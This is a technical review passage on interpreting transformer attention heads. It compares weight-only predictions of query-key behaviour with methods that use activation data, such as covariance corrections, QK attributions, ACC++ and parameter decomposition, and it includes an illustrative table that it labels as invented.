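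*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of attention connections between tokens instead of the number of weights. After further training, GPT-2 used only 0.22% of its possible connections and OLMo-7B, a larger open model, used 0.44%, while their losses rose by only about 0.02 and 0.04. Much of the attention in the original models may therefore be unnecessary, and failing to explain that part from the weights may not matter much. But the training didn't penalise superposition in the weights, so the new models' QK matrices could be just as hard to interpret.

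### Does interference increase with depth?

None of these studies measures interference layer by layer. The total number of features is a poor explanation for a decline in reliability after the first layer. Each layer adds features to a residual stream of fixed width, but a first-layer head in GPT-2 small already has to distinguish 50,257 tokens with 64 dimensions. At that point the minimum for unrelated scores is already close to 1/√64, or 0.125, and it hardly changes as the number of features grows further.

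The number of features present at the same time could matter more. If a query and a key each contain eight equally strong features, 64 pairs contribute to the score. If each pair contributes about 0.125 with a random sign, the total would typically have a magnitude of about 0.125 × √64 = 1, which is as large as a real match. Vectors in later layers contain the outputs of more components, so they probably contain more features at once. Training can limit interference between features that often occur together, so this estimate is more likely to apply to unusual text.

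Random interference would weaken predictions but not reverse them on average. It could give individual scores the wrong sign, as in the example with three features, but errors in opposite directions would mostly cancel across many heads and pairs of tokens. A systematic reversal would require interference that usually opposes the real connections and outweighs them on ordinary text. Such interference would harm the model's performance, whereas the most effective weights in the one-layer study were all helpful.

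A more serious problem is that a summary of the weights, such as the trace, can have the wrong sign if accidental scores between rare features outweigh the scores that matter on text. One could test this by recomputing each head's predicted preference using only pairs of features that occur in the same text. Anthropic's researchers found that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku connect features that are never active together in millions of tokens. If leaving out such pairs improved predictions much more in late layers than in early ones, interference would be a good explanation for the decline in reliability.

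## Does adding activation data restore the predictions?

A token table can be wrong in several ways at once, so correcting one error may not make its predictions accurate. To find which errors matter, we can predict the same quantity several times, each time replacing an assumption with a measurement from the running model. Self-preference works well for this because every version of the prediction gives it a size and a sign for each head.

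### A test in five steps

The test needs ordinary text and a model with many heads per layer and no rotary encoding, such as OPT-13B. Averaging self-preference over all positions, with the earlier tokens as the comparison, gives one number per head. The folded QK matrix W stays the same throughout, and only the vectors around it change:

| Step | Vectors | What an improvement over the previous step suggests |
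|---|---|---|
| 1. Raw embeddings | Each token's embedding plus its position embedding | (starting point) |
| 2. Effective embeddings | The same, with the first MLP's output added | The first MLP changes how the stream represents a token |
| 3. Mean and covariance | The layer's measured mean m and activation covariance S, without individual vectors | Other components change the directions in which the inputs vary |
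| 4. Real activations, fixed norm | The real stream vectors, all divided by the layer's average σ | Tokens in the same text share information |
| 5. Exact score | The real vectors, each divided by its own σ | Differences in norm between tokens matter |

The covariance step treats tokens as independent and predicts a self-preference of tr(W S) divided by the square root of the head dimension. We can compute this trace without building S, because it equals the average of (x - m)^T W (x - m) over the layer's input vectors x.

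For each layer, we then compare every step with the exact result, using the rank correlation across heads and the share of heads with the right sign. The correlations in this table are invented:

| Step | First layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw embeddings | 0.97 | 0.45 | -0.40 |
| Effective embeddings | n/a | 0.80 | -0.10 |
| Mean and covariance | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Real activations, fixed norm | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
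| Exact score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first layer, raw embeddings and real activations are the same vectors, so any difference between those two rows would mean there is a mistake in the code. Effective embeddings don't apply there because the first MLP hasn't run yet.

In the invented middle layer, the first MLP accounts for most of the failure. In the late layer, raw embeddings tend to rank the heads in reverse. Effective embeddings remove the reversal but don't detectably predict the ranking, since with 40 heads a correlation of -0.10 is indistinguishable from zero. Adding the covariance improves the predictions most. This pattern would support the idea that later components cause the reversal by writing along directions that oppose the token table. Differences in norm would explain only the last 0.05 of the gain in correlation.

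A high correlation at the covariance step would not show that the weights alone are informative. That step uses each token's real score with itself and estimates only the average score with other tokens. The algebra therefore guarantees a good result unless tokens in the same text are strongly correlated. If they are, the test doesn't show whether heads copied information between positions or the text stayed on one topic.

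Superposition has no separate step, because the exact score already includes all the interference it causes. We could look for its effect by running the embedding steps twice, first weighting all vocabulary tokens equally and then weighting them by their frequency in the text. This is roughly similar to the effectiveness measure, which also discounts weights rarely used in text. If frequency weighting improved the prediction, accidental scores between rare tokens might have been distorting it, but the head might also treat rare and common tokens differently because the difference is useful.

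The size of each improvement also depends on the order of the steps. Normalisation comes last here, so its improvement includes only errors that remain after everything else is right. The improvement might be larger if we divided the embedding-based scores by σ. In the GPT-2 models without LayerNorm, the last two steps must give the same result.

### Three dimensions in Chinchilla

The five steps show which measurements help, but not what in the activations makes the difference. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. When Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions with options A to D, some of its heads attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the correct answer and copy that letter.

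They collected these heads' queries and keys from 1,024 prompts and split each one into an average and a deviation from it:

```
q · k = q_mean · k_mean + q_dev · k_mean
      + q_mean · k_dev  + q_dev · k_dev
```

The terms on the first line are the same for all four letters. On the second line, only q_dev · k_dev contained much information about which letter was correct. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the average query helps the head find answer letters among the other tokens.

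Three of the head's 128 dimensions captured about 65–80% of the variance in the deviations. When Lieberum and colleagues computed the attention to the four letters from these three dimensions alone, it worked as well as the original.

There are probably three dimensions largely because the questions have four options. Four points always span at most three dimensions once we subtract their average, and the keys do form four clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron. Questions with ten options might have needed up to nine dimensions.

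The three dimensions still worked when the options had different separators or the prompt had no introductory sentence. When random capitals replaced A to D, the dimensions recovered only a third to half of the loss. The activation data therefore revealed a simple mechanism inside a large head, but part of that mechanism was specific to the letters in the sample.

### Scores between features

QK attributions replace the tokens in a score table with features. Kamath and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few active features out of a large set. If feature i has direction f_i and strength a_i at the query position, and feature j has strength b_j at the key position, then

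```
x_q = sum over i of (a_i f_i) + bias + error
x_k = sum over j of (b_j f_j) + bias + error

score * sqrt(d_head) = sum over i, j of (a_i b_j f_i^T W_QK f_j)
                     + terms that contain a bias or an error
```

The method treats normalisation as linear around the actual vectors. The terms add up to the exact score however good the features are, so this is no evidence for the explanation. Kamath and colleagues therefore also changed features in the running model.

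One prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Several heads attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", partly because features for the name of an aunt or uncle are active there. Kamath and colleagues suppressed these features in the keys of roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. They needed to change so many heads, probably because later heads compensate. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

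A single attention score can combine several independent matches. With "Aunt Mary Sue", one match links "Mary" in the query with "the token after Mary" in the key. Another links features for an aunt's name in both the query and the key. The constant part of the query also matches features for names in general, so these heads tend somewhat to attend to names whatever the current token is. An eigenvalue summary would merge these matches into one number.

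The most direct evidence about eigenvalues comes from prompts that ask whether a banana is yellow or whether it is red. One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another group does so when they don't. Pairing "yellow" with "banana" raises the first group's scores and lowers the second's, while "red" has the opposite effect. When Kamath and colleagues replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads, attention shifted from the first group to the second and the model's answer changed from yes to no.

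The eigenvalues of W_QK tend to be positive for heads that detect agreement and negative for heads that detect disagreement. The sign of the eigenvalues therefore matches the behaviour of these heads in a large language model, even though that behaviour concerns facts about the world rather than copies of a token. The same heads also seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. But Kamath and colleagues noticed this pattern only after using activation data to find the heads, and only for a few of them, so it doesn't show how many other heads with similar eigenvalues behave differently.

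### Feature tables without a prompt

Once we have the features, we can leave out their strengths a_i and b_j and compute f_i^T W_QK f_j for every pair of features. This gives a table like the token table without running the model again. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of sparse autoencoders, provides such features for Gemma-2-2B. With about 16,000 features, the table for one head has some 260 million entries.

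For two heads in layer 13, roughly the middle of the model, many of the strongest entries match a feature with itself. In head 7, for example, two of the features respond to legal terms and to structured data:

| Query feature | Key: legal terms | Key: structured data |
|---|---|---|
| Legal terms | 0.32 | -0.32 |
| Structured data | -0.33 | 0.32 |

The head may need only one dimension to produce what look like four separate rules. If the two features point in opposite directions along a single axis with a positive eigenvalue, each matches itself and opposes the other with about the same strength. The table doesn't show whether the two features ever occur in the same text, so the negative entries could be meaningful or accidental.

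In head 0, one feature for numerical lists is on the query side of 14 of the 31 strongest entries. Without activation strengths, we can't tell whether this feature matters to the head or just has an unusually large effect in the table. These tables also ignore rotary encoding. As with tokens, the corresponding OV tables are generally easier to interpret, though some of their strongest connections look like nonsense.

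### Correcting singular vectors with the covariance

A feature table requires someone to train the features first. Singular vectors offer candidates that come from the weights, and activation data can correct them. For a head that matches a single query feature x with a single key feature y, Franco and colleagues proved exactly how overlap with other features shifts the singular vectors:

```
u is proportional to Σ_x^-1 x
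v is proportional to Σ_y^-1 y
```

Σ_y is the sum of y_i y_i^T over all features that can occur in the key, and Σ_x is the same for the query. Suppose there are two key features, (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the head should respond only to (1, 0). Then

```
Σ_y = 2  1        Σ_y^-1 (1, 0) = (1, -1)
      1  1
```

The singular vector points along (1, -1), which is 45 degrees away from the feature it detects. This direction is useful because it is perpendicular to the unwanted feature, (1, 1), which therefore has no effect on the head's score. Reading the singular vector as the feature itself would be wrong, but multiplying it by Σ_y recovers the feature, (1, 0).

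If all features vary independently and by the same amount, Σ_y is proportional to the activation covariance, so we can make this correction without knowing the features. In practice the match will be rougher. Franco and colleagues used a toy model with features spread about as unevenly as they estimate GPT-2's features to be. The singular vectors still had an average cosine similarity above 0.75 with the features, and correcting them could improve this considerably.

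Their estimate of unevenness in GPT-2 ranges from 10 to 55, depending on the layer. Singular vectors could therefore be a much better guide to features in some layers than in others. The range alone doesn't show whether they are a worse guide in later layers. The estimate also depends on features from sparse autoencoders.

In real models, Franco and colleagues measured a head's preference for the token it attends to as that token's score minus the average score of the other keys. They then split this preference into contributions from the head's singular components. In Pythia-160M, on heads already linked to the task with names, one to four components typically accounted for the whole preference. This pattern disappeared when they rotated the singular vectors at random but kept the singular values, so it isn't a side effect of a few large singular values.

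The largest contributions often came from components with some of the smallest singular values, so a researcher who looked only at the components with the largest ones would miss them. Activation data show which components matter on a given prompt.

The count of one to four components can be misleading because it stops as soon as the largest contributions reach the total. If four components contribute 5, 4, -4 and -1, the total is 4, so the first component is enough by itself, although two others are nearly as large. A separate measure of how concentrated the contributions are avoids this problem and shows the same trend during training.

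### Tracing which signals cause attention

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) combines these singular directions with the outputs of earlier layers. Its method, ACC++, starts with a head that attends from one token to another. It projects every earlier component's output onto every singular direction of the head's QK matrix. Each component-direction pair is a candidate signal.

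ACC++ estimates how much each candidate signal contributes to the attention weight after the softmax, so a signal that raises the scores of all keys equally counts as contributing nothing. It then removes the signals with the largest contributions one by one, recalculating the attention each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals show which earlier components to examine next, and the procedure repeats on those components. The whole process requires only one run of the model.

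In models with rotary encoding, ACC++ applies the rotation to the token vectors, so there is only one QK matrix to decompose instead of one for each distance. It treats biases similarly. This simplifies the algebra, but the vectors now depend on position, so the distance between tokens still matters.

For Gemma-2-2B on the task with names, the resulting graphs averaged 87 nodes and 215 connections, compared with 688 and 7,086 for an earlier version of the method. Most signals used only one singular direction. Franco and colleagues then had a language model describe each signal from the text where it was strongest, and tested whether the description fitted that text better than random text. The description fitted better for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2-2B. This test is weak because a vague description can pass it.

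ACC++ identifies which of the many possible connections between heads the model uses on a given prompt, which composition scores can't show. These connections change with the prompt. In GPT-2 small, the signals between heads depend strongly on the order of the names. When Franco and colleagues translated the task into other languages, the model reused many of the same components but often sent different signals between them. The weights were the same throughout, so a description of what a head reads on English prompts might be wrong for French ones.

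### Covariances for a chosen feature

Sometimes we already have a guess about what a head matches and want to know where it represents it. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* describes a method that needs neither trained features nor a decomposition of the weights. For each query q, it takes a key that matches on the chosen feature and one that doesn't, keeping everything else as similar as possible. It then computes

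```
D = average of q k^T over matching keys
  - average of q k^T over non-matching keys
```

The number of large singular values of D shows how many dimensions the feature occupies, and the singular vectors show where it lies in the query and key spaces. Since the trace of q k^T is q · k, the trace of D equals the average unscaled score for matching keys minus the average for non-matching keys. Self-preference is the special case in which the matching key is the token itself. The sign of the trace shows whether the head favours or avoids matches, which the singular values can't show.

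The method worked well on toy heads that had enough dimensions for all their features. Its first test in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct was on heads that pick out items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories, including fruits and animals, occupied one dimension. Exchanging this five-dimensional part between two tokens' keys moved much, but not all, of the attention from one token to the other, so the heads must also use information that the method hadn't captured.

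Another test used prompts that placed nine objects in labelled boxes and ended with a question about where one of them was. The heads found the right box partly by the order of the objects and partly by the object's identity. Order took up two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten. Swapping either part alone moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. Because attention scores are linear in the query, the method can show how much of each score neither part explains. This remainder is useful because gaps can go unnoticed when a method always accounts for the full score.

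The main limitation is that someone has to name the feature in advance. If a head in a late layer does something nobody has thought of, this method won't find it.

### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition uses activation data to break up the weights, so it doesn't require a guess about features. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces that each read one direction and write another. Unlike singular components, the pieces can outnumber the matrix's dimensions and needn't be perpendicular. Training favours decompositions in which only a few pieces are necessary for any one input. It also tests them by removing the pieces judged unnecessary, in the combinations that would do the most damage.

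A QK matrix then becomes a sum over pairs of one query piece and one key piece. Bushnaq and colleagues calculate from the weights how strongly each pair interacts, with a separate value for each distance because the model uses rotary encoding. But the weights don't determine whether an interaction usually raises or lowers the attention score. A piece that reads along direction v responds positively to some vectors and negatively to others, so they had to measure the average sign of its response on text. This measurement, which a weight-space prediction of sign lacks, is enough to make the interaction strengths meaningful.

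In the model's second layer, the largest query piece and the largest key piece interact strongly at short distances and weakly or negatively at longer ones. Both are necessary on more than 96% of tokens. This pattern suggests that the two pieces make heads attend to recent tokens, and removing the query piece did greatly reduce attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. The same query piece also interacts with a key piece for punctuation and line breaks. That interaction is strongest at longer distances, and its range differs from head to head.

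Both behaviours are spread across several heads. The head that most clearly attends to the previous token gives that token only about 60% of its attention. Analysing this head's QK matrix alone would mix previous-token attention with the head's other behaviours and miss previous-token attention in the layer's other heads.

Bushnaq and colleagues also asked whether these heads carry the same information. They compared the spaces that the heads' OV matrices read from and write to, weighting each direction by how much the activations vary along it. This resembles weighting eigenvalues by variance, whereas the projection kernel weights all of a head's dimensions equally. The reading spaces overlapped about as much as random spaces would, or slightly less, and the writing spaces overlapped slightly more than random ones. These small differences are only weak evidence that the heads move different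 information.

### Pairing weights with activation features

It is unclear how well this approach works in larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, pair each piece of a weight matrix with one activation feature, and a piece counts only at tokens where its feature is active. Training requires the features to rebuild the activations and the active pieces to reproduce the matrix's output. They compared the result with their own runs of Bushnaq and colleagues' method on one matrix in each of three models. A language model saw four texts that activate a piece and one that doesn't, and had to find the odd one out:

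| Matrix | Cao and colleagues | Bushnaq and colleagues' method | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 0, MLP input | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13, MLP output | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-3-8B, layer 17, attention output | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The scores fall from top to bottom, but the model and the type of matrix change along with the layer, so the decline is not evidence about depth. None of the three is a query or key matrix.

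A decomposition of all 72 weight matrices in GPT-2 small is more relevant to attention. It contains a query piece and a key piece that contribute strongly to the attention of L8H6, one of the inhibition heads in the task with names. When Cao and colleagues removed this pair from the weights, the attention the head uses for the task largely disappeared. The pair's inputs include pieces of L3H0, which detects repeated tokens, and of an induction head in layer 5. This agrees with earlier experiments and locates the mechanism in specific parts of the weights. Some pieces were less specific than the behaviour they were meant to explain, such as one for any token that follows a name.

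Bushnaq and colleagues decompose the original matrix into pieces that add up to it, together with a remainder term. Cao and colleagues require only that the active pieces reproduce the matrix's output on the training text. Their pieces are easier to interpret, but there is less reason to expect them to describe what the model does on very different text.

### What still counts as a prediction?

A prediction made from weights alone applies to every prompt. Adding activation data makes it less general, and some methods lose more generality than others. Effective embeddings lose little because their vectors come from the weights and text only determines which tokens to include. An activation covariance must be measured in each layer, and it then gives a prediction for every head in that layer. That prediction depends on the kind of text used for the measurement, so the same head could have positive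 self-preference on prose and negative self-preference on code.

QK attributions and ACC++ explain attention scores rather than predict them, because they take their vectors from a run of the model that has already computed those scores. Their conclusions become predictions only if someone applies them to new prompts, as Lieberum and colleagues did by changing the letters.

We could add a similar check to the five-step test by measuring the mean and covariance on English prose, predicting each head's self-preference from them, and comparing the predictions with the head's behaviour on Python code. If the predicted signs were still right in the late layers, one measurement might be enough for most purposes. If they were right only on other English prose, the covariance would have restored the predictions only for text like the sample.
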